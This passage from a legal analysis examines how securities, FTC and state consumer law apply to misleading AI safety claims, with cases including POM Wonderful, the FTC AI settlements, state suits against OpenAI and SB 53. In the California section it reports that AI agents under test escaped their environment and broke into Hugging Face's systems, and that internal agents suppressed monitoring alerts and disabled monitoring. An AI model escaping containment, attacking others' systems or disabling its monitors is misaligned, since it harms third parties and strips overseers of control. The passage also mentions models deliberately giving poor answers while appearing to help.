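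An efficacy claim says that a product works, as in "our filter protects children". The company needs a reasonable basis for the claim, which the FTC assesses using factors such as the type of product, the harm if the claim is false, how easily the company could gather evidence and how much evidence experts would consider reasonable. An establishment claim also suggests that science has proved that the product works. If it names particular evidence, such as "three outside laboratories tested our filter", the company must have exactly that evidence. If it appeals to science more generally, such as "tests prove that our filter protects children", the company needs enough evidence to convince the relevant scientific community.

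These rules put much more of the work on the speaker than securities law does. An investor has to identify the fact a developer left out, whereas the FTC can ask for the developer's evidence and compare it with what experts would require. The FTC still has to prove that the evidence fell short, but it doesn't have to determine how safe the model is, which would probably be impossible for severe risks.

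Developers would reply that nobody agrees on what counts as adequate evidence of AI safety. This defence is weaker for the claim "tests prove that our filter protects children" than for "our filter protects children", because a developer shouldn't say that something has been proved if researchers don't yet agree on how to prove it.

### POM Wonderful: thirty-five million dollars of research

POM Wonderful sold pomegranate juice and supplements. By 2010, the company, its owners and an affiliate had spent more than $35 million on pomegranate research, and POM's advertisements emphasized the results. None of the failings Srinivasan described involved made-up data.

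In one small study, ten patients with narrowed arteries drank the juice for a year, and a measure of plaque in their arteries fell by up to 30%. It rose by 9% in nine patients who didn't drink the juice. Two larger trials, with 73 and 289 patients, then compared the juice with a placebo and found no significant difference. Both trials had ended by 2006, but POM continued to advertise the 30% figure until 2009 without mentioning either.

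Another trial measured the juice's effect on erectile dysfunction with two questionnaires. On the first, a single question that had not been scientifically validated, 47% of the men reported an improvement with the juice and 32% with the placebo, a difference that just missed statistical significance. On the second, a validated 15-item questionnaire, the difference was far from significant. POM's press release named both questionnaires but gave results only for the first. A system card that named two tests of a model's resistance to misuse but gave a score for only one would mislead readers in the same way.

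POM also reported that a marker of prostate cancer growth took 54 months to double in patients who drank the juice, up from 15 months. It didn't mention that the study had no control group, or that all the patients had already received treatment such as surgery or radiation, which commonly slows the marker's rise anyway. Similarly, a developer might credit a new safeguard with a drop in harmful answers that began when the developer retrained the model.

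The FTC found 36 of POM's advertisements and other promotional items false or misleading. The D.C. Circuit upheld the FTC's finding that POM was liable, although the court reviewed only 19 of the items in detail. Neither the FTC nor the court had to decide whether pomegranate juice is good for the heart. The FTC's experts said that a claim to prevent or treat disease required at least one randomised, controlled trial, and none of the studies POM cited was good enough to support its claims. The court accepted this even though some of POM's experts disagreed, because it had to uphold factual findings supported by substantial evidence.

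POM had described some results as "promising", "initial" or "preliminary". In its commentary on the ruling, the FTC quoted its earlier conclusion that one or two such adjectives do "not alter the net impression", particularly when they put a positive spin on the studies. A plain statement that the evidence was inconclusive might have been enough. Orexigen's investors won a similar argument about its "preliminary" heart results, but they also had to address scienter. POM's former president argued that the FTC had not shown he knew the advertisements were misleading. The court held that the FTC didn't need to show this, because it sought only an order to stop, not money.

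POM won on one point. The FTC had ordered it to have two randomised trials before making any future disease claim. The court reduced this to one on free-speech grounds, because requiring two could keep useful, truthful information from consumers.

### The AI cases: claims without the tests to support them

Between November 2024 and April 2025, the FTC announced four cases over how well AI products performed. The companies settled without admitting the allegations.

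| Company | What it claimed | What the FTC alleged | Main terms of the order |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Evolv (November 2024) | Its AI scanners detected weapons and ignored harmless items | The scanners missed weapons in schools and stopped pupils over laptops and water bottles | No misleading claims about detection; some schools could cancel their contracts |
| IntelliVision (December 2024) | Its facial recognition had "zero gender or racial bias" and had learned from millions of faces | It lacked evidence for the bias claim and had trained on images of about 100,000 people | No claims about accuracy or bias without reliable testing |
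| accessiBe (January 2025) | Its AI tool could make any website meet a standard for disabled users | The tool did not do so; the company also presented paid reviews as independent | $1 million payment; no such claims without evidence |
| Workado (April 2025) | Its tool detected AI-written text with 98% accuracy | Independent tests put its accuracy at 53% on general text | No accuracy claims without reliable evidence; notice to customers |

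Evolv's case is the closest to AI safety, because schools bought its scanners to protect children. In October 2022, a scanner failed to detect a seven-inch knife that a student then used to stab another student. The FTC challenged what Evolv had told schools about the scanners, but didn't accuse the company of causing the attack.

Workado's 98% accuracy claim shows how the choice of test can make a figure misleading. According to the FTC, the company told customers that its tool could handle many kinds of writing, but the underlying model had been trained to classify only academic text. On general text, it did little better than chance. A developer that tests its safeguards only in English could mislead users in the same way by publishing one overall refusal rate.

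In the IntelliVision case, Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner and now the FTC's chairman, wrote separately that because IntelliVision had not defined "bias", it had to be able to support every reasonable meaning consumers might give the word. Under the same approach, a developer that called its chatbot "safe" without defining the word would need evidence for each reasonable reading. A parent, for example, might take it to mean that the chatbot won't discuss drugs, won't reveal a child's secrets or won't encourage an unhealthy attachment.

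accessiBe's standard was about access for disabled people, but the lesson also applies to developers that claim to meet a published safety standard. They need evidence that they meet it. They should also be careful about presenting an evaluator they paid as independent.

### Rytr and the FTC's current policy

Rytr sold an AI writing assistant that could turn a few words from a user into a customer review with specific details the user had never supplied. In 2024, the FTC accused the company of giving people the means to deceive others and obtained an order banning it from selling any service for writing reviews. The case concerned what customers might do with the tool rather than Rytr's own claims about it.

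JD Supra's *FTC Reverses Rytr Consent Order Amid Push for Federal AI Standards* reports that the FTC set the Rytr order aside in December 2025 because it unduly burdened AI innovation, contrary to the Trump administration's AI policy. Christopher Mufarrige, who runs the FTC's consumer protection bureau, objected to condemning a service "simply because it potentially could be used in a problematic manner". This suggests the FTC won't pursue developers just because someone could misuse their models. It gives developers little reason to expect leniency for misleading claims about their own products, and the FTC announced the Workado case after Ferguson had become chairman.

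In September 2025, the FTC also opened an inquiry into companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or emotional support. It ordered Alphabet, Character.AI's owner, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they test for harm to children and teenagers and what they tell users and parents about the risks. The inquiry is a study and doesn't accuse any of the companies of breaking the law, but they have to provide the kind of internal information needed to check their public safety claims.

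The FTC's most recent major AI proposal is about accuracy. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing the agency to explain when federal deception law overrides state laws that require changes to AI models' "truthful outputs". The deadline was March 11, 2026, according to Tech Policy Press' *The FTC's AI Preemption Authority Is Limited* (2026). The FTC (2026) released a proposed policy statement in July by a 2–0 vote and took comments until the end of the month.

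Under the FTC's proposal, a company could be deceiving users if it secretly steers a model away from the correct answer. Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Seeks Comment on AI Accuracy Policy Statement* (2026) describes the FTC's theory that AI companies' marketing has led users to expect the best answer the technology can give. The FTC doesn't consider it deceptive in itself when a model makes things up because of technical limits, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Ideological Manipulation* (2026). Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* (2026) explains that companies could avoid liability with prominent and persistent disclosures of what the model is designed to do besides answer correctly.

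Noble and Tsukayama (2026) oppose the proposal in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, arguing on behalf of a digital rights group that the government shouldn't make itself the judge of truth. In *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement*, Sayyed (2026) accepts that users deserve to know when a system pursues goals they wouldn't expect, but thinks parts of the proposal depart from established law. The International Center for Law & Economics doubts that the FTC Act can override state laws as the proposal suggests.

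The FTC is mainly worried about ideology, but its theory could also affect safety measures. A model that openly refuses to explain how to grow a dangerous virus misleads nobody, but one that appears to help while deliberately giving a poor answer might be deceptive under the proposal, unless the developer had told users that it might do this. The theory could also support stricter safety enforcement, because if years of marketing can imply a promise of accuracy, years of talk about safety might imply a promise of adequate testing.

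### What the FTC can't do

Section 5 covers trade, so it applies to a safety claim only if the claim relates to a product that people might buy or use. An executive's testimony to Congress about the long-term risks of AI would usually fall outside it. Claims made to organisations can count, as in the FTC's case against Evolv.

Only the FTC can enforce section 5, so a parent who relied on a misleading claim depends on the agency pursuing the matter or on state law allowing a suit.

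The FTC also has less power to obtain money than it once did. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), a case against a payday lending business, the Supreme Court unanimously held that the FTC's main power to seek court injunctions does not allow it to obtain refunds for consumers. The FTC can still seek refunds by first winning an administrative case and then proving in court that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent, which brings back some of the difficulty of proving a guilty state of mind. It can seek penalties of more than $50,000 per violation from a company that breaks an existing order, but a developer's first misleading safety claim might lead to little more than a promise not to do it again.

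### A promise to parents and a line in a system card

Suppose the hypothetical developer advertises its chatbot to parents with the sentence "Tests prove our chatbot is safe for teenagers." The chatbot responded appropriately 99% of the time in 1,000 simulated short conversations about self-harm, but only 80% of the time in 200 long ones. The advertisement mentions neither result.

The FTC would have a strong case. Many parents would take the sentence to cover the way teenagers use chatbots, including for hours at a time. The claim is express and about safety, so the FTC would presume that it is material. Omitting the result for long conversations makes the claim a half-truth, and fine print about mistakes would not cure it. If the developer had never run the long test, it would have had no known 80% figure to disclose, which would help it under Rule 10b-5(b). That would not protect it under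 the FTC's rules, because it would have claimed proof without testing the conversations that worried parents most.

The company could instead write, "In simulated conversations about self-harm, our chatbot responded appropriately 99% of the time in short chats and 80% in long ones." Its marketers would not want to publish this sentence, which is fairly good evidence that the 80% figure is material.

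The developer's system card is harder for the FTC to challenge. It includes the sentence "The model passed our biosecurity tests" but omits the failed first round. The substantiation rule doesn't help the FTC much, because the developer cites its own tests as the evidence and the model did pass them. The FTC would have to argue that the sentence is a half-truth, judged from the viewpoint of the card's expert readers. These readers expect some retesting, so the omission might mislead them only if the developer had changed nothing important between the rounds.

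Even then, the FTC would need to show that the omission was likely to affect a customer's decision. A researcher who studies the card but never buys or uses the model makes no such decision, and a bank choosing a model to summarise contracts may not care how it did on biology. The FTC could rely on its presumption that safety information is material, but the developer would answer that the danger is to the public, not to the bank. Both defences would be much weaker if the developer copied the same sentence into an advertisement for a home chemistry tutor, because the readers would be parents and students.

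## State lawsuits over OpenAI's safety statements

Between June and November 2026, at least ten states sued OpenAI, partly over its public statements about safety. Neither the SEC nor the FTC appears to have sued a leading AI developer over safety claims. No court appears to have ruled on whether OpenAI misled anyone, so the states' accounts of its conduct remain allegations.

### What a state has to prove

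State consumer protection laws resemble section 5 of the FTC Act, and state judges often follow the FTC's interpretations. Florida's statute requires courts to give those interpretations great weight, and in 2003 the state's Supreme Court defined deception much as the FTC does.

The main difference between state and FTC cases is that a state attorney general can ask for a penalty for every violation, while the FTC usually can't obtain penalties for a company's first deceptive claim. Florida and Arizona both allow up to $10,000 for each wilful violation. In Florida, a violation counts as wilful if the company should have known that its conduct was deceptive. California's maximum is only $2,500, but the state doesn't have to prove wilfulness. The California Attorney General's complaint against the carmaker Hyundai, *People v. Hyundai*, describes these penalties as mandatory.

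The total penalty depends on what a judge counts as one violation. In 2020, a California judge ordered Johnson & Johnson to pay about $344 million over its marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The judge found that the company's leaflets listed some complications but left out serious ones it knew about. The judge counted about 275,000 violations, based largely on how many leaflets and other marketing materials the company circulated, and charged $1,250 for each. An appeals court upheld most of the penalty in 2022 but cut it to about $302 million, because the state hadn't proved what sales staff said in conversation. If a judge treated each of a million visits to a developer's safety page as a violation, the maximum penalty in California would be $2.5 billion.

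Section 17200 of California's Business and Professions Code prohibits "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practices. Fraud is easier to prove under this law than in a securities case, because the attorney general must show that a statement was likely to deceive the public, but not that the company intended to deceive or that anyone relied on the statement. Courts ask whether a significant portion of reasonable consumers could be misled. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), the California Supreme Court confirmed that the test covers true statements that are likely to deceive or confuse.

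California courts have held that an omission is fraudulent under section 17200 only if it contradicts something the company said or if the company had a duty to disclose the omitted fact. Arizona's statute is broader as written. It prohibits leaving out any material fact in connection with a sale or advertisement if the seller intends others to rely on the omission. Arizona could therefore use it against a pure omission, but would have to prove that intent.

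### Florida: "safe by default"

Florida sued first, on June 1, in a state court in Highlands County. Its attorney general, James Uthmeier, accused OpenAI of suppressing internal safety warnings and deceiving users, according to PBS's *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman*. Most of the ten counts in the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) are about harm, such as those for negligence and defective design, but one alleges deception under the state's consumer law and another alleges common-law fraud.

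Florida Phoenix's *ChatGPT creators knew product would cause harm, Florida argues in lawsuit* (2026) reports that the complaint opens with a screenshot of OpenAI's parental controls page, which describes the controls as "Built with safety in mind". Florida's reply begins "Not so." The table lists the main statements that Florida challenges. The last column is an interpretation of the allegations, since no judge has classified any of them.

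| Statement | Fact said to contradict it | Likely class |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Built with safety in mind" | Parents don't have to link a child's account to theirs, and those who do get alerts only in "limited situations" | Puffery, unless the page implies stronger controls than exist |
| Safety is "core to our mission" | OpenAI cut short its safety testing to launch before a competitor | Puffery |
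| "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default" | ChatGPT gave teenagers dangerous advice, and its free version did not check users' ages | Half-truth; a lie if the default protections did nothing |
| ChatGPT goes through adequate safety testing (Florida's summary) | OpenAI tested its 2024 model GPT-4o for a week when it needed months | Opinion; also a half-truth if OpenAI left out what its testers had said |
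| Advertisements show ChatGPT helping to run a farm and manage users' health | It makes serious mistakes, which the advertisements don't mention | Half-truth |
| ChatGPT is a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket" | In one study, about 45% of AI chatbots' answers about world events contained errors | Probably puffery |

Florida bases its fraud count mainly on the claim about teenagers, which OpenAI posted on LinkedIn. OpenAI's lawyers will probably stress the word "helps", since a filter that stops only half of all dangerous answers still helps. But a parent could reasonably take "safe by default" to mean that a teenager can use ChatGPT alone without serious danger. Under the FTC's approach, OpenAI would be responsible for that meaning if a significant minority of parents read it that way.

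The fraud count is harder to prove than the consumer law count. Florida alleges that OpenAI knew "or should have known" that ChatGPT was unsafe for teenagers, but showing that OpenAI should have known would prove only negligence, which isn't enough for fraud. Florida also alleges that consumers relied on OpenAI's assurances, but it doesn't name any consumer who did.

Much of Florida's evidence of danger consists of individual tragedies, including the deaths of teenagers who had confided in ChatGPT. These can show that a danger exists and that OpenAI knew about it, but not how common it is. Florida also cites studies that give rates. In one, 90% of the time, chatbots supported a depressed teenager's plan to spend a month alone in her bedroom. In another, 15% of teenagers who used chatbots had been encouraged by them to take risks or harm themselves. But both figures cover several chatbots,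 so they are weak evidence about ChatGPT.

#### One week of testing

According to Florida, OpenAI learned in early 2024 that Google was about to release a new model, and moved the launch of GPT-4o up to the day before Google's. Florida also alleges that Altman personally overruled safety staff who asked for more time. One employee said that colleagues had planned the launch party "prior to knowing if it was safe to launch". OpenAI's own preparedness team, which assesses catastrophic risks, later admitted that the process was "squeezed".

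These are the most damaging allegations in the complaint for a developer that talks about its testing, but Florida doesn't connect them to a particular statement by OpenAI. In its list of deceptive statements, Florida accuses OpenAI of "falsely representing that ChatGPT goes through adequate safety testing" without quoting the company. The obvious place to look for such a statement is the GPT-4o system card, which OpenAI published in August 2024, but Florida doesn't cite it.

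Florida's list also omits the promise in the complaint that is easiest to check. OpenAI announced that a team working on the control of highly advanced AI would receive 20% of the company's computing power, but the team allegedly got 1–2%, mostly on old hardware. A promise is a lie if the company never intended to keep it, and it can become misleading if the company keeps repeating it after changing its plans. An investor might well care about this shortfall, but Florida would have more trouble showing that it affected anyone's choice of chatbot.

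OpenAI also published some of the facts that Florida says it concealed. Florida cites OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 to argue that the company has known since at least 2023 that its models might advise people on committing crimes. That report could help OpenAI in a shareholder suit, but it would help much less against Florida, because few parents read a technical report before letting a child use a chatbot.

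Florida alleges that OpenAI's failure to warn was both deceptive and unfair. Pleading both is sensible because, under *International Harvester*, a company's complete silence about a danger can be unfair even if it isn't deceptive. But OpenAI wasn't completely silent. It advertised its product's safety to families, so an argument that its silence about the dangers implied nothing to them would be weak.

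#### The claim against Altman

Florida wants to hold Altman personally liable on every count except fraud. A Florida appeals court held in *KC Leisure v. Haber* (2008) that a company officer can be liable under the state's consumer law for directly participating in a deceptive practice. Florida alleges that Altman approved OpenAI's safety policies, chose which features to release and overruled staff who wanted more time to test GPT-4o.

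But much of the material on him concerns his dealings with people who were not consumers. For example, he allegedly told OpenAI's directors in December 2022 that a safety panel had approved features of GPT-4 when it had not approved all of them. If true, this might damage his credibility as a witness, but it doesn't show that he misled ChatGPT users.

OpenAI has since responded to similar allegations from other states. It said it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" that many rivals lack, and that "no system can be perfect", according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), a Platformer newsletter article. Florida has asked for a jury trial. Its complaint appears to be the latest significant step in the case.

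### Arizona and seven other states

On October 14, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits against OpenAI in their own courts. Each suit relies on the state's consumer fraud law, as Opsahl reported in *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT* (2026). Arizona's Kris Mayes is the only Democrat among the eight attorneys general.

Arizona accuses OpenAI of consumer fraud and deceptive practices that put minors at risk (Filips, 2026, *Arizona sues OpenAI over ChatGPT safety concerns and consumer fraud*). The state alleges that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from telling parents, friends or the authorities. Associated Press' *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports that the states also accuse OpenAI of misleading people into thinking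 ChatGPT undergoes adequate safety testing.

OpenAI would consider the claim that ChatGPT is safe to be puffery, but consumer law may treat it as a factual claim, as the FTC's chairman suggested for undefined words like "bias". The claim would be a half-truth if OpenAI left out that ChatGPT sometimes urges teenagers to keep secrets from their parents, and a lie if safeguards OpenAI had described did not exist. The claim about adequate testing is an opinion, which implies that OpenAI had a reasonable basis for it. The states also object that OpenAI didn't adequately disclose known risks, which would be a pure omission unless leaving out those risks made one of OpenAI's statements misleading.

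One of the states' theories, that ChatGPT pretends to be compassionate, doesn't fit any of these classes. Florida counts ChatGPT's use of "I" and emotional language among OpenAI's false representations. No OpenAI employee wrote ChatGPT's replies, but a company can mislead through its product's behavior, as a shop does when it sells a rebuilt television tube that looks new. OpenAI would answer that users know they are talking to software. Florida says some young people may not fully understand this.

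OpenAI also said in its response that nearly nine in ten teenage users use ChatGPT for learning, information, skills or productivity, and that teenagers spend under 15 minutes a day on it on average (Levy, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, 2026). The average gives little information about heavy users, whom the states are most worried about. If 95% of teenagers spent five minutes a day on ChatGPT and the other 5% spent three hours, the average would still be just under 14 minutes. Nothing suggests that OpenAI's figures are wrong, but a parent would learn more from the share of teenagers who use ChatGPT for more than two hours a day.

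In August, OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers with stronger protections around subjects such as suicide. The Associated Press notes that all the incidents in the suits may have happened before then. The change could reduce the need for a court order, but it wouldn't cancel penalties for earlier statements. The states doubt that the new version is safer, and the child advocacy group Common Sense Media has found that some of its protections don't work as intended.

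At a press conference about the suits, Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, quoted Altman's remark that the world should accept "some bad things happening" in return for the benefits of AI. The quotation may be effective politically, but it is an odd choice for a deception case because Altman was openly stating an opinion and warning listeners that the technology will do some harm.

The states want civil penalties, damages and changes to ChatGPT. Some also want to restrict the development of self-improving AI models unless OpenAI can show that the models are aligned with human values, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). That remedy would be hard to justify by deception alone, since a judge who found only that OpenAI had misled consumers would more naturally order it to correct its claims. Like Florida's case, these suits appear to have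 gone no further than filing.

### California: "constant oversight"

California's suit, filed in San Francisco on November 16, concerns OpenAI's experiments rather than ChatGPT's conversations with users. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of misleading its customers and the public about how carefully it ran such tests.

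| What OpenAI allegedly told the public | Fact said to contradict it | Likely class |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It kept experimental tests under strict control | Staff ignored or missed signs, in the weeks before the attack, that agents had escaped | Opinion or puffery; a half-truth if OpenAI already knew of escapes |
| Its tests had constant oversight | OpenAI learned of the attack from Hugging Face, days later | Lie if nobody was monitoring; half-truth if the monitoring often failed |
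| It used appropriate safeguards throughout development | It deliberately left out or removed some safeguards during experiments | Half-truth |
| Its test environments were secure and its monitoring robust | OpenAI broke its own policies and had evidence that its safeguards were too weak | Opinion with an implied basis |
| It disclosed 27 incidents in which it lost control of agents | It told investigators about more than 80 | Depends on how it presented the 27 |

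The introduction to California's complaint paraphrases the assurances about control and oversight instead of quoting them, and the exact words will matter. "Constant oversight" is easier to disprove than "strict control", because one unmonitored experiment would make it false. But California alleges that OpenAI "ignored *or missed*" the signs, and a company can miss something while it is watching. If OpenAI's monitoring ran constantly but worked poorly, the statement would be literally true but misleading, because readers assume that constant oversight would usually catch an escape.

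The claim about safeguards throughout development is the clearest example of a half-truth. California says that OpenAI puts safeguards in the models it releases but removes them in some experiments. This can be reasonable, since testers may need an unrestricted model to learn what it can do. But a customer who reads about safeguards at every stage won't guess that some experiments run without them, and a company can explain this in a sentence.

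The figures of 27 and more than 80 incidents come from Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). OpenAI's statement was false if it said the company had found 27 incidents in total when it knew of more than 80, but it may not have misled anyone if it presented the 27 as examples. The company might also have found the others after it published the 27, or used a broader definition when it answered the investigators. Its internal records should contain the dates and definitions. Of the factual disputes in the ten suits, this is probably the most important for selective safety reporting.

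OpenAI's later statements could raise similar questions. In October, it said its review of misaligned models had found nothing close to the July incident. A month later, California alleged that OpenAI and others had identified "similar attacks". Both statements could be true, because an attack can resemble the one on Hugging Face and be much less serious. Whether OpenAI's October statement was misleading depends on how readers would have understood "close to" and on what OpenAI had found by then.

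#### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit appears to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He said that since July the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated with the attorney general. California disputes that OpenAI has cooperated, saying it has answered the state's subpoenas with blog posts, public information and redacted messages.

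The argument that other labs have the same problem somewhat weakens the claim that OpenAI was unusually careless, but it's a poor answer to the deception claim. A company can mislead people by saying it has a problem under control, even if its competitors have the same problem.

The publications are more useful to OpenAI, at least for statements it made after them. In October, it reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. Anyone who read that report would have had less reason to believe that oversight was constant. But California now cites the same report as evidence against the company, and other developers will take note of that when they decide what to publish.

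#### SB 53 and the remedies

The caption of California's complaint cites section 17200 and the state's public nuisance law. Neither the caption nor the introduction mentions SB 53, California's AI safety law, which has its own ban on misleading statements. SB 53 could still matter to the case, because section 17200 also prohibits "unlawful" practices, which the state can prove by showing a breach of another statute. In the introduction, the state alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies", which would be relevant to a claim based on SB 53.

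California is seeking up to $2,500 for each violation by each of the two named defendants, OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. It also wants the court to make OpenAI give up profits from the alleged violations and end the alleged nuisance. The nuisance claim doesn't depend on what OpenAI said, so a judge could order safer testing without deciding whether any statement was misleading. The court doesn't appear to have ruled on any major issue yet.

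### A tested comparison: New Mexico v. Meta

A jury has already considered a similar case against Meta. In 2023, New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, sued the company after investigators opened Facebook and Instagram accounts in the names of invented children and received sexual messages and material. The state argued that Meta had told the public its platforms were safe despite its own research and staff warnings about serious dangers to children.

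At the trial in early 2026, jurors saw internal messages and reports. They considered specific statements by Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive; Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram; and Antigone Davis, Meta's head of safety. Meta's lawyers argued that the company worked hard to protect children and had openly acknowledged that some harmful material got past its defences.

In March, the jury found that Meta had made false or misleading statements and had engaged in unconscionable practices that exploited children's inexperience. It set penalties of $375 million. New Mexico allows up to $5,000 per violation, so the jury must have counted at least 75,000 violations. Meta said it would appeal. A separate public nuisance claim was left for a judge to hear in a second phase. By October, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, the consumer protection approach had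 won $942 million from Meta. That figure evidently excludes Meta's $18 billion settlement with nearly every state in August, which also required new safety measures for children.

A jury's verdict isn't a precedent for other courts, and New Mexico had evidence that most of the states suing OpenAI don't have yet. Florida relies heavily on newspaper articles and public remarks by former employees. California has an admission about more than 80 incidents but says OpenAI won't share the details. If judges let the suits continue, the states can demand test results and internal messages like those the New Mexico jury saw.

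The New Mexico judge dropped Zuckerberg as a defendant in 2024, but his statements still counted against Meta at the trial, so Florida could lose its claim against Altman and continue to use his words against OpenAI. One of OpenAI's likely defences is that it said no system can be perfect. The New Mexico jury heard a similar argument from Meta, which had acknowledged that some harmful material got through, and still found that Meta had misled the public.

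## Laws that require safety reports, and the free-speech limits

Deception law rarely applies to a developer that says nothing about safety. After *Macquarie*, investors can't sue under Rule 10b-5(b) over a pure omission, and the FTC would have to prove that the silence was unfair. California and New York have passed laws that require large developers to publish safety reports. A large developer that doesn't publish one breaks the law even if it has misled no one. If it does publish, an omission can turn the report's statements into half-truths, to which deception law can apply.

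*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, gives a second reason for such laws, which is that governments know too little about AI risks to write detailed rules. California therefore lets companies design their own precautions but requires them to disclose the evidence, which officials can check.

### What SB 53 requires

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of its duties apply only to *large* frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

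The law concerns catastrophic risk, which it defines narrowly. A single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to destroy more than $1 billion of property. The model must also contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human supervision; or by escaping its developer's or user's control. A chatbot that encourages one teenager to self-harm falls outside the definition, so SB 53 would add nothing to most of the state suits over ChatGPT.

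SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework covering ten topics, including their thresholds for dangerous capabilities, their safeguards and their use of outside evaluators. Developers choose what to promise in the framework, but they must then keep those promises. They can change the framework if they publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

The developer must also publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report summarises the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how far outside evaluators took part. A system card can serve as the report. This requirement covers only assessments that the developer carries out under its own framework. The developer can therefore leave out an extra test it did out of curiosity, unless omitting the result would make something else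 in the report misleading.

SB 53 also bans every frontier developer from making "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. Large developers are also banned from making such statements about whether they follow their frameworks. As written, the ban applies to statements made to any audience, and the state doesn't have to show that anyone bought a product, relied on the statement or lost money. The ban could therefore cover an executive's testimony to Congress, which section 5 of the FTC Act usually wouldn't.

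The ban exempts statements that a developer makes in good faith and that are reasonable in the circumstances. *Omnicare* protects an honest opinion unless it misleads readers about its basis. SB 53's exception also covers false statements of fact, but only if the developer was reasonable as well as honest. Suppose a spreadsheet error leads a developer to report that its filter blocked 99% of requests for help with biological weapons, when the true figure is 90%. If the error appeared in a registration statement, the company could be liable under section 11 however careful its staff had been, but under SB 53 careful checking would probably be a complete defence.

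A California Assembly analysis lists this exception among the amendments that narrowed the bill. The amendments also cut the maximum penalty, which was originally $10 million. It is now $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the attorney general can sue for it. Section 17200 may be the greater threat to a large company, because its penalties can reach $1 million after only 400 violations.

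SB 53 bans all frontier developers from making misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but its penalty clause covers only large ones, so a smaller developer faces no fine under SB 53 for breaking the ban. The attorney general could perhaps sue such a developer under section 17200's ban on unlawful practices.

Developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe the kind of information removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. If a developer redacts a bad result to avoid embarrassment, investigators can later compare the two versions.

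SB 53 requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, normally every three months. The public can't obtain these summaries through a records request. The law also protects employees who work on severe risks if they report a violation to the attorney general, so the state can learn about omissions that no reader could spot.

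One objection to the ban, posted on LessWrong under *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, is that companies have a reason to avoid discussing catastrophic risk if any statement about it might turn out to be misleading. *Macquarie* created the same problem for investors, but SB 53 limits it by requiring large developers to address catastrophic risk in their frameworks and reports. The law can't make their executives discuss it in interviews, and some may well say less.

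### New York and Connecticut

New York's governor signed the first version of the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended one on March 27, 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, copies much of SB 53, including the ban on misleading statements and the good-faith exception. The main differences are that it requires frameworks to describe the developer's methods "in detail" and sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents. It also creates an office within the state's financial regulator to receive the reports, with large developers sharing the cost.

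Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that the amendment cut the maximum penalties by 90%. The act creates no right for private citizens to sue. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

Connecticut's law instead protects whistleblowers. Section 2 of the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026), known as SB 5, protects frontier developers' employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risk. It also requires large developers to set up an anonymous internal reporting channel by January 1, 2027, but it doesn't require a public safety report or ban misleading statements. Other parts of the act deal with companion chatbots and AI in hiring, according to Hunton's *Connecticut Signs Comprehensive AI Bill into Law*.

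| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Connecticut SB 5, section 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In force from | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | October 1, 2026 |
| Public framework and transparency reports | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ban on misleading safety statements | Yes, with a good-faith exception | Yes, with the same exception | No |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident to the state | 15 days | 72 hours | None |
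| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1,000 |

Connecticut's law could still matter in a fraud case, because the developer must share employees' reports with its officers and directors at least quarterly, except with any officer or director whom a report accuses. Once the chief executive has received a report, the company would struggle to deny scienter by claiming ignorance of what it said.

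### Complaints so far

On December 19, 2025, Anthropic became the first major developer to explain how it would comply with SB 53, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Less than two months later, OpenAI faced the first prominent accusation of breaching the law.

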